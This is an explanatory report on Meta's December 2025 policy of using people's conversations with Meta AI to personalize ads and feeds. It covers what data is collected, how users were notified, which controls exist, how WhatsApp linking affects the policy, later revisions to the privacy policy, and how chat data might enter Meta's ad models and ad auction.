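# Using chatbot conversations to personalize ads: Meta's December 2025 policy and comparable policies at other companies

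## Meta AI, advertising and the change of December 2025

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, also runs Meta AI, a chatbot that answers typed and spoken questions. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people say to Meta AI and the company's other AI features to help choose the ads and posts they see on its apps. Meta announced this rule, the December 2025 policy, on 1 October 2025.

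Much of the dispute over Meta's policy is about whether telling a chatbot something is comparable to clicking "like". In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the mild example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and might then start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for hiking boots. Meta called such chats "another signal", comparable to posting a video about hiking or liking a page on the subject. Thirty-six organizations disagreed in *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), a letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. The letter was addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law. The signatories argued that conversations are substantially more sensitive than ordinary data about behavior because they can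 reveal mental health concerns, personal relationships and political views.

### Where Meta's money comes from

Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. In *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, Nusca (2025) put the share at 98% of a projected $196 billion for the year. The share was similar in the third quarter of 2025, when ads brought in $50.08 billion of $51.24 billion, or 97.7% (PPC Land, 2025). Of the remainder, $690 million came mainly from paid business messaging on WhatsApp and Meta Verified subscriptions, and $470 million came from Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses.

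A company in this position can earn more by showing more ads or by getting a higher price for each one. Meta did both over the following year. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 10% more ad impressions (times an ad was shown) and a 14% higher average price per ad than a year earlier, while total revenue rose 26% to $64.60 billion. Better knowledge of users can help with both. Posts that suit a person keep them scrolling, which makes room for more ads, and an ad that suits them is worth more to the advertiser. In the same release, Meta credited its AI investments with extra advertising revenue from "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization". Those investments cover far more than chat data, and none of these figures isolates what conversations contribute, so growth since December 2025 is not evidence that the policy has increased revenue.

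Meta's capital expenditure that quarter was $34.91 billion, slightly more than the $32.79 billion in cash its operations generated. Nusca thought the policy was "in many ways" inevitable because Meta had to pay for its AI staff and infrastructure somehow. This is a journalist's guess at Meta's motive, but it is reasonable given the company's accounts.

### Ad personalization and what the advertiser receives

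Ad personalization means using data about a person to choose which ads they see, so a hiker can see an ad for boots even while looking at a cousin's wedding photos. An ad for boots in a hiking magazine also reaches hikers, but the publisher matches it to the page, so nobody needs to know who the readers are.

An advertising signal is a piece of data that changes a system's prediction of how a person will respond to an ad. Liking a page about mountain trails is a signal for boot ads if people who like such pages buy boots more often than other people do. A private fact that doesn't change the prediction is not a signal, so a banal conversation can be worth more to an advertiser than an intimate one.

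Advertisers do not normally receive any of this data. A boot maker, for example, pays Meta to show its ads to an audience. It may describe that audience itself, such as adults in Colorado with an interest in the outdoors, or let Meta's software find likely buyers. Meta does the matching, shows the ads and reports totals, such as how many people saw the ad and how many clicked on it, but does not provide names or transcripts. It is therefore inaccurate to say, as critics often do, that Meta "sells your conversations", since the data is valuable to Meta largely because Meta keeps it. An advertiser can still learn something about a person who clicks on an ad aimed at a narrow group and lands on its website, because it can guess that the visitor belongs to that group.

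Data from AI interactions may also leave Meta. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, compared the old and new versions of Facebook's privacy policy for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms of service. The new version allows Facebook to share information from AI interactions with "integrated partners". Naidu also found that Facebook had removed a statement that it would not share identifying details such as usernames with third parties unless users put them in their messages to the AIs. The removal does not show that Facebook has started sharing these details, but users can no longer point to that commitment.

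### Five uses of a conversation

Suppose a woman in Denver asks an assistant which boots to buy for her first winter hikes. The company that runs the assistant can do five separate things with her question.

1. It can answer the question. The text goes to a language model, the software that composes the reply, and sometimes it goes further. Clark (2023), in *Privacy Matters*, Meta's privacy statement for the launch of its assistants, wrote that the company may share certain questions with partners such as search providers in order to give more current answers.
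2. It can store details for later answers. The system notes that she lives in Denver and is new to hiking, and it supplies those notes to the model when she comes back next month to ask about a weekend trip. People usually call this feature memory. The notes belong to her account and affect only what she is told.
3. It can train models on the exchange. Engineers add the conversation to a large body of text and use it to adjust the model for everyone. Her boots hardly matter here, although there is a risk that a personal detail will surface in a reply to a stranger. Clark wrote that Meta trains and tunes its models to limit that possibility.
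4. It can use the conversation to choose ads elsewhere. The assistant's reply looks exactly as it would have looked anyway, and the boot ad turns up later in her Instagram feed.
5. It can show her an in-chat ad, meaning an ad inside the conversation itself, perhaps directly under the answer. The company can pick such an ad from the words of her question alone, without building or consulting any profile of her.

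Under the December 2025 policy, Meta uses conversations to choose the ads it shows elsewhere, as well as the posts and videos it recommends. Choosing ads this way is probably the hardest of the five practices for a user to notice. An in-chat ad appears next to the words that prompted it, but an ad for boots on Instagram could be based on a chat, a liked page or a visit to a shop's website.

Showing ads in chats is a separate decision from using chats to personalize ads, and Meta has not ruled it out. In October 2023, Meta told a US senator that it had no "specific plans" to put advertising in its AI agents' responses (Meta, 2023). The privacy policy that Naidu examined provides for personalized ads "in AI at Meta", Meta's collective name for its generative AI features. That wording would allow ads in or around its chatbots.

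A company can adopt any one of these uses without the others, and Meta now runs two assistants under different rules. On 8 September 2026 it launched Muse, an agent that can send email, fill in forms and make purchases. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent keeps what it learns about a person for later use, and Meta trains its models on people's interactions with it unless they object. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) reports that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's ad systems and that, according to Meta, the product contains no advertising. People can reach Muse through WhatsApp, where Meta has also offered Meta AI, so they cannot tell which rule applies just from the app they are using. Muse shows that Meta can run a personalized assistant without sending its conversations to the ad systems, but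 the arrangement may not last. The Next Web pointed out that the advertising promise is a policy Meta could revoke, at least until it releases a planned version that encrypts each user's data with a key only the user holds.

Training, ad personalization and memory are separate uses of chats, so they have separate controls. A setting that stops a company from training on someone's chats may not stop it from using the same chats for ads, and deleting a stored memory may not stop either use.

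Opt-in consent is agreement that a person must give before a use of their data begins. An opt-out is a setting that stops a use of data that is on by default. The difference mostly affects people who do nothing, since their data is used only under an opt-out rule. Many people never open a settings page, so the default can decide the outcome for most users. The December 2025 policy offers neither form of choice. Users can still adjust which ads they see, for example with Meta's Ads Preferences tool, but as Nusca noted, they cannot opt out of having their conversations used. EPIC and its co-signatories asked the FTC to treat opt-in consent as the minimum for adults and to rule out making money from young people's data altogether.

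### From the first assistant to the December 2025 policy

The main dates are these:

- 27 September 2023: Meta launched its AI assistants. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) presented Meta AI as a beta, or test version, for users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in the United States. With it came 28 chatbot characters, some of them played by celebrities.
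- 27 January 2025: Meta announced a more personalized assistant. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) described a memory feature for one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, which the company had begun to introduce at the end of 2024. The feature covered the United States and Canada, and it could store details that users asked it to keep as well as details that it picked up from context, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta AI can now remember details from your chats* (2025).
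- 1 October 2025: Meta announced the December 2025 policy.
- 7 October 2025: the date Meta set for the first notices to users, by email and inside its apps.
- 16 December 2025: the policy took effect in most regions. The European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea were the exceptions at launch.

In January 2025, Meta introduced personalization that used what it knew about people to make its assistant's answers more relevant to them. Under the December 2025 policy, Meta uses information from people's conversations with the assistant to personalize their feeds.

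The idea of using chats for ads dates back almost to the launch of Meta's AI assistant and characters in 2023. On launch day, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to urge a pause. Markey (2023) was worried mainly about younger users, and he listed invasive data collection and manipulative advertisements among the likely harms. The same day, Clark told users that Meta would use what they shared with its AI features "to improve our products and for other purposes", without naming advertising. In its reply to Markey, dated 25 October 2023, Meta said that the launch did not change how it used data to personalize ads, and that it did not use the content of people's personal messages for ad targeting. But it also said that it "may consider" using interactions with its assistant and characters for other purposes, including ads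 personalization.

EPIC told the FTC that Meta did not disclose until 1 October 2025 that it would use AI chats to personalize ads and content, and that Meta's earlier public statements named training as a purpose but not advertising. That seems accurate as a description of what ordinary users had been told. But Meta had raised the possibility two years earlier in a letter to a senator, which few of its users can have read. The letter helps Meta's case only a little, because telling a legislator that a company might do something is much weaker than telling users that it will. It does, however, make it hard to see the policy as something Meta improvised late.

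### How many people use Meta AI

In its October 2025 announcement, Meta said that more than 1 billion people used Meta AI every month. In January, Zuckerberg had told investors that he expected a "highly intelligent and personalized AI assistant" to pass 1 billion users in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A few months later, he said at Meta's annual shareholder meeting that Meta AI had reached 1 billion users.

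Meta's figure of a billion monthly users probably overstates how many people hold conversations with the assistant. eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* cautioned that it was unclear how many of them had sought out the chatbot and how many had used it passively, through features built into Meta's apps. Roytburg (2025) listed Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the Ray-Ban Display smart glasses as places where Meta has put the assistant. Someone who once tapped on a suggested question may count the same as someone who talks to Meta AI every evening, though the second person supplies far more material for ads. The figure also doesn't measure how many people the December 2025 policy covers, because Meta left out some regions.

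Meta reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in September 2026, but its highlights for that quarter include no separate count for Meta AI. The 1 billion figure for Meta AI is a year old and includes both heavy and incidental users. Even if only a small fraction of those people confide in the assistant, that is tens of millions of people a month.

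## Which conversations are used, how users were told and what they can control

The December 2025 policy covers more than typed chats with the Meta AI assistant. Meta's announcement refers to people's "interactions with AI at Meta", and its Privacy Center gives both the assistant and AI Creative Tools, its image features, as examples of AI at Meta, so asking for a picture of a puppy on a beach counts as an interaction. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* adds Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated videos, and the AI features on its Ray-Ban smart glasses. In 2023, Meta gave a narrower purpose for such data. Clark told people who used AI stickers, small generated pictures for chats, that Meta used their searches to improve its sticker models.

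### What Meta collects from an interaction

Meta's announcement covers both spoken and typed conversations. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that Meta would also treat questions spoken to its glasses as advertising signals. Meta says that it uses the microphone only with permission and only while a person is using a feature that needs it, and that an indicator light shows when the microphone is on. This does not affect what Meta does with a question once someone has asked it, though it may reassure people who suspect their phones of listening in.

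Naidu found that Facebook collects the assistant's responses as well as people's prompts, the actions they request and the feedback they give. If the woman in Denver asks about winter boots and the assistant recommends a brand, the record contains that brand even though she never typed its name. According to the policy wording Gizmodo quotes, prompts can also include "media", so a photo of a worn-out sole would be collected too.

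Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 16 December, ends with a list of data types for each purpose. The list for personalization, which covers feeds, suggestions and ads, includes "Interactions with AI at Meta and related metadata". Metadata is information about an exchange, such as when it took place, rather than what people said in it. The list also includes posts, hashtags, purchases and GPS location, so chats add to a large stock of data. Meta cautions that what it actually uses depends on the person and "could include any of the following".

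The ads may also appear outside Meta's own apps. In *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) found that the purposes for using AI interactions include personalizing ads on Meta Audience Network, through which Meta places ads in other companies' apps. The woman in Denver could see an ad for boots in another company's puzzle game.

### Older chats, teenagers and private messages

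According to MacRumors (2025), conversations from before 16 December 2025 are excluded. Meta's announcement said the company would start using people's AI interactions after the changes took effect, but did not specify how old those interactions could be. Even if earlier conversations are excluded, the assistant's memory could carry information from them into later ones. For example, Meta AI could save a detail in spring 2025 and mention it in an answer in January 2026. Because Meta collects responses as well as prompts, that answer would be a new interaction containing old information. The announcement does not address this case.

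The announcement also makes no exception for users under 18. When Fortune raised the risks to young people, a Meta spokesperson pointed to Instagram's Teen Accounts. These accounts start on the strictest setting for sensitive content, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen it. "This is no different for interactions with AI at Meta," the spokesperson said. But that setting controls which posts Instagram recommends to teenagers, so the answer does not settle whether Meta uses a 15-year-old's chats to choose ads. EPIC and its co-signatories later asked the FTC to rule out this kind of use.

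Meta's December 2025 policy is clearer about ordinary messages between people, despite some false claims to the contrary. It has a separate category for "Messages you send and receive, including their content", which Meta lists under running and improving its products and under safety, but not under personalization. This fits what the company told Senator Markey in 2023. Personal messages on WhatsApp are also end-to-end encrypted, so Meta cannot read them.

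A private message loses this protection if someone shares it with the AI. Gizmodo quotes a definition of prompts that includes messages that "you or others" share with AI at Meta. If a friend pastes someone's text about a divorce into Meta AI and asks how to reply, that text becomes part of the friend's interaction. Naidu noted that Facebook also records what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages and content that the user shared with them. The personalization list likewise covers information that "you or others" exchange with AI at Meta. The policy's wording would therefore allow Meta to personalize a person's ads using something that only their friends have told the assistant, though there is no evidence that it does.

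### WhatsApp and the Accounts Center rule

Early reports differed about WhatsApp. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that conversations there "won't be used for ads for now". Republic World's *Meta Will Now Use Your Chats With Meta AI to Personalise Ads* (2025) named WhatsApp in its headline alongside Facebook and Instagram.

Meta uses a person's chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp to choose ads on its other apps only if they have added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, its tool for linking accounts. Meta says that it uses information, including interactions with Meta AI, across accounts in the same Accounts Center. If someone has not added WhatsApp, their interactions with Meta AI there "will not be used to personalize experiences across different accounts". TechRadar was therefore right only about people who have not linked WhatsApp.

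Meta's account-linking rule only limits the movement of data between accounts. If a user in Denver has linked WhatsApp to Instagram and asks Meta AI about boots on WhatsApp, Instagram can show her boot ads. If she has not linked them, her question should have no effect on Instagram. But if she asks the same question in the Instagram app, Instagram can use it for her feed there whether or not the accounts are linked.

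The words "across different accounts" also leave some doubt about ads within WhatsApp. Unlinked users have a commitment about ads on Meta's other apps, but no equally clear one about ads on WhatsApp. In *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025), a June announcement about ads in Status (temporary posts) and Channels (broadcasts), Meta said it would choose those ads using "limited info", such as a person's city or country, their language, the Channels they follow and how they respond to ads. It ruled out using personal messages, calls and group membership. The announcement doesn't mention chats with Meta AI, and it is about six months older than the December 2025 policy.

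Linking a WhatsApp account to an Accounts Center is optional. According to Meta's *Adding your WhatsApp account to an Accounts Center*, people who link WhatsApp can sign in to several apps at once and share a WhatsApp Status to Facebook or Instagram Stories, but they also allow Meta to use information across the linked accounts to personalize ads. Some users opted out of sharing WhatsApp account information to improve Meta's ads in 2016, and linking opts them back in. Linking does not affect whether Meta uses messages to businesses.

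Meta says that it stops combining information within seven days of a person removing WhatsApp from Accounts Center, but that information it has already combined stays combined. The policy's start date therefore had some practical importance. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Meta will use your AI chats to target ads* offered advice on what to do "before December 16". If older chats are excluded, deleting them by that date would have had no effect on ads, but unlinking WhatsApp by 9 December would have allowed the full seven days for the separation to take effect before the policy began.

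The announcement states the rule for all accounts, so it should also apply to separate Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta explains the choice to keep accounts in separate Accounts Centers on a help page, but that page applies only to the European Region, so users elsewhere cannot rely on it.

### What the notices told users

Christy Harris, a privacy and data policy manager at Meta, told reporters at a briefing that people already assumed the company was using their chatbot conversations for ads. She said Meta wanted to be "super transparent about it" and to give people a heads-up "even if people already thought that we were doing this". Roytburg took the quotation from CNBC.

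Meta scheduled the notices to users to start on 7 October, ten weeks before the policy took effect. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Will Use AI Chat History*, the notifications and emails included the line "Learn how Meta will use your info in new ways to personalize your experiences." The line doesn't mention AI, chatbots or ads. Users had to read further to find out what was new, and people often dismiss notifications without doing so.

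The press release, by contrast, mentioned both generative AI and ads in its first bullet point, and news coverage was extensive. Meta did not hide the policy from the public, but the opening line of its notice was much vaguer than what it gave to journalists. Harris's point about what people already believed does not justify the difference. If most users did expect their chats to affect their ads, Meta had little to lose by saying so in the first line. Harris also cited no survey in the remarks that Roytburg reports, and users who expected the practice may not have accepted it.

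In its Privacy Policy, Meta commits to notifying users before it makes material changes, so that they can review the new version "before you choose to continue using our Products". Ten weeks is a reasonable period for that review, but users could only choose whether to keep using the products, not whether to accept this particular use of their data.

Readers who opened the revised policy would have found AI interactions in its list for personalization. But Naidu found that Facebook's new version no longer detailed the information Meta uses to choose ads. It also dropped its explanation of the factors that shape the Facebook Feed and the links for managing them. Some of this may have moved, because the December policy links to separate pages on how Meta chooses ads, but it now takes more clicks to find out how the system works.

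### What each control does

Meta described users' options under the heading "You're in Control". The day after the announcement, the company confirmed to the news service MLex that users would not be able to opt out "under current plans" (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*). The two statements are consistent only if "control" means adjusting what Meta shows people.

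The first tool Meta named was Ads Preferences, where people can ask to see fewer ads on a topic or from an advertiser. If the woman in Denver asks for fewer ads about outdoor gear, she should see fewer ads for boots. But Meta can still use what she said about winter hiking to recommend trail videos, or to show her ads on a topic she didn't think to limit, such as cabin rentals. She also has to guess which topics her conversations have touched on. Proton, which sells privacy software and so has a commercial interest here, says many ad preferences need regular attention because they can change with how a person uses the apps.

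Feed controls similarly let people see less of certain posts and videos, but Meta can still use the conversation that prompted the recommendation for other purposes.

Meta also listed the choice between speaking and typing. This lets users control the microphone, but it does not affect whether their conversations are used for ads, because Meta uses both kinds. The same heading includes the excluded topics, such as health and religion, but Meta chooses these and users cannot add their own.

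Keeping WhatsApp out of Accounts Center is the strongest of the listed options because it stops Meta from using WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads on its other apps. It helps only people who confide in Meta AI on WhatsApp, not those who talk to it inside Facebook and see ads there.

Meta did not list deleting chats among the controls in its announcement. It told Roytburg that people can "reset or correct an AI" in settings and that its general privacy policy determines how long it keeps the data. Under that policy, Meta offers tools for deleting information and decides how long to keep it "on a case-by-case basis". Deleting a conversation may well limit how Meta can use it later, but Meta has not promised in the announcement or the policy's retention summary that deletion also removes interests its systems have already inferred. Its treatment of unlinked WhatsApp accounts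 suggests those interests may remain, so someone who deletes a chat about boots could still see ads for boots.

The remaining option is not to use Meta AI, which MacRumors called the only way to keep AI conversations out of ad targeting. This works for a person's own conversations, but it is harder than it sounds because Meta has built AI features into apps that people open for other reasons, and users might not think of some of its AI tools, such as those for images, as chatbots. Avoiding Meta AI also has no effect on what friends tell it.

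### Changes during 2026

Meta revised its Privacy Policy on 23 July 2026. ConductAtlas' *Meta Privacy Policy* (2026), a change record from a service that monitors companies' terms, lists 150 modified sentences, six removed and one added. The record's summary, written by a language model, describes most of the changes as editorial and reports no material expansion of the data practices Meta discloses. This is a fair description of most of the 150 modified sentences, since many differ only in British or American spelling.

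However, at least one change is more than editorial. In December, the list of data for personalization included "Metadata about content". ConductAtlas's line-by-line comparison and the copy of the new policy in toolongdidntread's *Privacy Policy* (2026) both give the July entry as "Metadata about content and messages, subject to applicable law". Meta's American text of December also had the shorter entry, so the difference does not come from comparing a British version with an American one.

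Meta's policy now allows it to use facts about people's messages, such as when they send them, to personalize feeds and ads. The list of information used for personalization still doesn't include the content of messages between people. The practical effect of the new wording is unclear, because the December list already included the "time, frequency and duration" of a person's activities on Meta's products, which could cover some of the same information.

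The July revision also describes AI features that create content and "perform actions." Meta introduced it as an update about "agentic AI capabilities" and launched the Muse agent less than two months later. The personalization list makes no exception for agents, so it does not guarantee that Muse stays separate from the ad systems.

Two other changes to the document look less important for chats. In May 2026, ConductAtlas reported that Meta had removed 438 sentences, but described this as a restructuring that relocated disclosures about consumer rights. The version it captured that month still had the effective date of 16 December 2025. In August, ConductAtlas recorded a small edit that added a notice for US residents. Separately, in July Meta began using purchases and other activity reported by outside businesses to personalize the Facebook Feed and Meta AI's answers, according to eWeek's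 *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026).

The phrase "under current plans" had left open the possibility of a later opt-out, but the July policy lists no such setting. In the policy's list of tools for managing information, a link called "Your information and permissions" replaced "Off-Meta activity", which covered data from outside businesses. ConductAtlas shows the other entries unchanged, including ad preferences and the options to download or delete information.

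## How a conversation becomes an advertising signal

Suppose the woman in Denver opens Instagram and asks Meta AI which boots to buy for her first winter hikes. Before a boot ad appears in her feed, Meta's systems infer an interest from the chat, combine it with other data about her, predict how she would respond to each candidate ad, and run an auction to choose which one to show. Meta has described the prediction and the auction in some detail, since both apply to every ad it shows. It has published far less about how it infers interests from chats.

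### From a chat to an interest

Meta covered this step in one sentence of its October 2025 announcement, writing that it "may learn" of an interest in hiking from a chat. It did not explain how its software analyzes the chat or whether one passing mention is enough. Mistakes seem likely either way. For example, a man who asks about hiking boots for his sister's birthday may have no interest in hiking himself.

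Software could perform this step in at least two ways. It could attach a label such as "hiking" to the person's account, or it could convert the conversation into a list of numbers that the ad models take as input. A label would lose most of what the woman in Denver said, including that she is a beginner and hikes in winter. The numbers could preserve some of that detail, but she would find them much harder to inspect or correct. Meta's hiking example sounds like a label, but it is only one sentence in a press release and doesn't rule out the other method.

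Meta has software that could analyze chats for advertising signals. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (July 2026), chief financial officer Susan Li told investors that a large language model analyzes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for qualities ranging from topic to tone. Meta can then pass the results to its ranking and recommendation systems. Li was talking about public posts, so the idea that Meta handles chats similarly is an inference.

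On the same call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had launched an incognito mode for its assistant on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app, for conversations "that even Meta can't see". If that description is accurate, Meta cannot extract interests from what people say in this mode, so users can keep some conversations out of ad personalization. They did not have this option when the December 2025 policy took effect.

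### From an interest to a list of candidate ads

An interest in hiking can affect which ads Meta considers showing someone. Advertisers can describe an audience by its interests, upload a list of email addresses, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble their existing customers, as Instagram explains on a help page. If a boot seller asks for Colorado adults interested in hiking, the woman in Denver enters that audience only once Meta has inferred that she is interested. Her chat could therefore make her eligible for an ad she could not have seen the day before.

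Instagram limits how advertisers can reach people under 18 and offers fewer audience categories for ads about credit, jobs or housing. These limits apply to advertisers' choices. The page does not make clear whether Meta's own models may use a chat about moving house to predict who will respond to an apartment ad.

Even after audience selection, too many ads remain to score each one in full every time someone opens an app, so a system called Andromeda first narrows the pool. It selects several thousand relevant ads from tens of millions, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. An interest inferred from a chat could help a boot ad get selected at this stage too, although Meta has not said that Andromeda uses chats.

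### How GEM learns from activity

Meta's largest model for predicting responses to ads is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which it launched in 2025. In an engineering post that November, Meta called GEM a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then reused for narrower tasks.

Meta trains GEM on the content of ads and on people's behavior toward both ads and organic posts, which are posts that nobody paid to promote. Meta divides this data into attributes, such as a person's age and location or an ad's format, and sequences, which list a person's clicks, views and other interactions in order. Older systems compressed each person's history into a short summary, which risked losing useful detail. GEM uses the full sequence, which can contain thousands of events.

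The order of events can change which ad makes sense. Social Media Today quotes an example from Meta about someone who has just booked a room at a ski resort. An older system might have kept showing that person ads for ski resorts, whereas the newer one would show ads for lift tickets, ski equipment or luggage. Chats could provide similar clues. A question about which boots to buy suggests that the person plans to buy a pair, while a question about blisters from new boots suggests that they already have and that socks might be the better ad.

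It is unclear whether GEM receives chats. Meta does not list conversations with its assistant among the model's training data. It says GEM will eventually learn from interactions with ads and organic content across text, images, audio and video, but these may not include chats. Chats could ease a problem that Meta's engineers describe. People interact with ads billions of times a day, but meaningful signals such as clicks and conversions (actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases) are sparse. Someone who asks which boots to buy reveals an intention that a model would otherwise have to infer from scattered clicks.

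GEM mostly does its work by teaching other models. Meta has hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of its apps, and these have to respond quickly and cheaply. The company uses three main techniques to pass GEM's knowledge to them:

- Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher". GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a student learns from them, so Meta adds a component that adjusts them using the most recent real outcomes.
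- Representation learning turns raw data into compact sets of numbers that capture what matters for prediction. Smaller models can use these without repeating GEM's work.
- Parameter sharing lets a smaller model reuse parts of a larger one directly.

Some of the smaller models learn directly from GEM, while others learn from intermediate models that specialize in one domain. What GEM learns from people's reactions to video ads on Instagram can also improve predictions for the Facebook Feed.

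None of this requires GEM to memorize the woman's question. If Meta does use chats here, the models could learn from many other people how often a question about winter boots precedes a purchase. When she opens Instagram, a smaller model needs only a record that she asked such a question. The December 2025 policy allows Meta to use her question this way.

### How the auction picks an ad

The remaining ads compete in an auction for the space in her feed, and the ad with the highest "total value score" wins. Instagram names three factors in this score. The bid is the amount the advertiser offers. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that she will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app. Ad quality reflects feedback from people who saw or hid the ad, along with faults such as sensationalized language.

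Instagram does not give the arithmetic on that page. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a vendor's guide for advertisers, gives it approximately as:

**Total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality**

Multiplying the amount an advertiser will pay for a sale by the chance that the ad produces one gives the expected value of showing the ad once. If an advertiser will pay $20 for a sale and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000, each showing is worth 2 cents.

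The following example uses invented numbers and ignores ad quality. A general store and a boot seller both want to reach the woman in Denver.

| Ad | Bid per sale | Estimated action rate | Value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General store | $20 | 0.10% | $0.020 |
| Boot seller, before the chat | $10 | 0.15% | $0.015 |
| Boot seller, after the chat | $10 | 0.30% | $0.030 |

Before the chat, the general store wins the ad auction. The user's chat about hiking doubles the boot seller's estimated action rate, and the boot seller now wins with a bid half the size of the general store's. Neither advertiser has changed its bid or learned anything about the user.

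A smaller change in the prediction might not have changed which ad she saw. The boot seller needs a rate above 0.20% to win, so a chat that raised it from 0.15% to 0.18% would have left the general store's ad in place. The chat could also help the general store, which may sell boots too. If the store's rate rose to 0.15%, the two ads would tie at $0.030. A signal changes which ad she sees only when it helps a losing ad enough more than the winning ad to overtake it.

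Even for the winning ad, the model predicts only about three sales per 1,000 showings, but small differences add up at Meta's scale. In the example, the value of the best available ad rises from $20 to $30 per 1,000 showings. Meta's revenue doesn't necessarily rise by $10, because it depends on what the winner pays, and Instagram notes that it may make adjustments that affect both outcomes and prices.

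Instagram says its predictions for an ad improve as more people view it, give feedback or buy something. So if people who chat about hiking don't buy boots, the models should learn to give those chats less weight.

### How long a chat counts

Meta has not said in its announcement or its account of GEM how far back it can draw on chats. It does publish time limits for some other signals. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, covers the posts Facebook suggests from accounts that people may not follow. To predict whether someone will like a post, the system can use the number of likes they gave to a topic over the last 30 days. To predict whether they will share it, the system can use a list of the posts they shared over the past 180 days. To predict whether they will join a group, it can use pages liked in the last week.

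Conversations with Meta AI do not appear among these signals. That is weak evidence that Facebook ignores the conversations, because Meta lists only some of the significant signals and warns that they change frequently. The description also does not cover ads.

The published periods vary so much that they are little help in estimating how long a chat affects ads. Meta also describes GEM's capacity in events rather than days, which makes the duration even harder to estimate. A few thousand events might cover a short period for someone who scrolls through Instagram all evening and a much longer one for someone who rarely opens it. If Meta adds chats to these event sequences, a question about boots could affect the second person's ads for much longer.

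### What chats add to ad performance

Meta regularly tells investors and engineers how much its ad systems have improved. Meta (2024) reported gains from learning from sequences of activity, and it gave several newer figures on its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), including some for Lattice, a design that lets one large model replace many specialized ones. The table lists these figures with those for GEM and the ones Li gave in July 2026.

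| Period | Change to the ad system | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Learning from sequences of activity | 2–4% more conversions on select segments |
| Second quarter of 2025 | GEM | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Lattice extended to app ads | Nearly 3% more conversions for those ads |
| Third quarter of 2025 | New ranking model, in testing | More than 2% more conversions on Instagram |
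| Third quarter of 2025 | Andromeda's models combined | 14% higher ad quality on Facebook |
| Second quarter of 2026 | New models of users' interests, with GEM and sequence learning | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Early pilots using language models to understand preferences | 1% more app event conversions on Instagram |

These percentages should not be added together, because they cover different ads, apps and measures, and Meta may be crediting more than one system with the same gains. For example, AdExchanger, citing Zuckerberg, credits improvements to Andromeda with roughly the same 5% and 3% gains that Meta's engineers attribute to GEM.

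On the Meta call, Li attributed the 15.7% figure to models that analyze "ads and organic activity", together with GEM and sequence learning. Neither she nor Zuckerberg named conversations with Meta AI as an input to the ad models or gave a figure for what those conversations contribute. The 15.7% figure is large and comes after the policy took effect, but that isn't enough to credit chats for it. In the pilots behind the 1% result, language models helped Meta understand users' preferences, but this does not mean that users' chats with a language model supplied the data.

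Like revenue, ad performance before and after December 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of chat data, because Meta was already reporting gains before it used chats and was adding computing power at about the same time. In its account of the fourth quarter of 2025, PPC Land reports that Meta doubled the cluster of processors it uses to train GEM. A fair test would exclude chat data from ad personalization for a random group of users and compare their responses to ads with everyone else's. Meta could run such a test, but it did not report one on the July call.

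The average effect may well be modest because many chats will add little to what Meta already knows. If the woman in Denver follows six hiking pages, her question about boots may barely change the prediction, but it could change it a lot if she has never shown an interest in the outdoors. The effect may also be limited because WhatsApp chats can affect ads on Instagram and Facebook, Meta's main ad businesses, only if people have linked their accounts. Zuckerberg said in July that people use Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any other Meta service.

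But the supply of chats is growing. Zuckerberg said the number of people using Meta AI each day had risen 60% since the company rebuilt it around its Muse Spark model. Even if the average effect of chats is small, the effect on particular purchases can be large. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two mattresses may be worth much more to a mattress company that week than someone who asks for a joke.

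The value of any one source may also become harder to isolate. Li said Meta is building foundation models to recommend organic content and ads at the same time. In such a system, a chat could bring in revenue by improving the choice of posts, even if it made no ad more relevant.

### Activity elsewhere that shapes Meta AI's answers

Information also flows in the opposite direction. A July 2026 change lets Meta use activity reported by other businesses, including the games people play and the things they buy, in feeds and in Meta AI's answers. Meta had long used these reports to choose ads. It described the wider use in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), published in June. The change was to start in the United States and a number of other countries, with more to follow.

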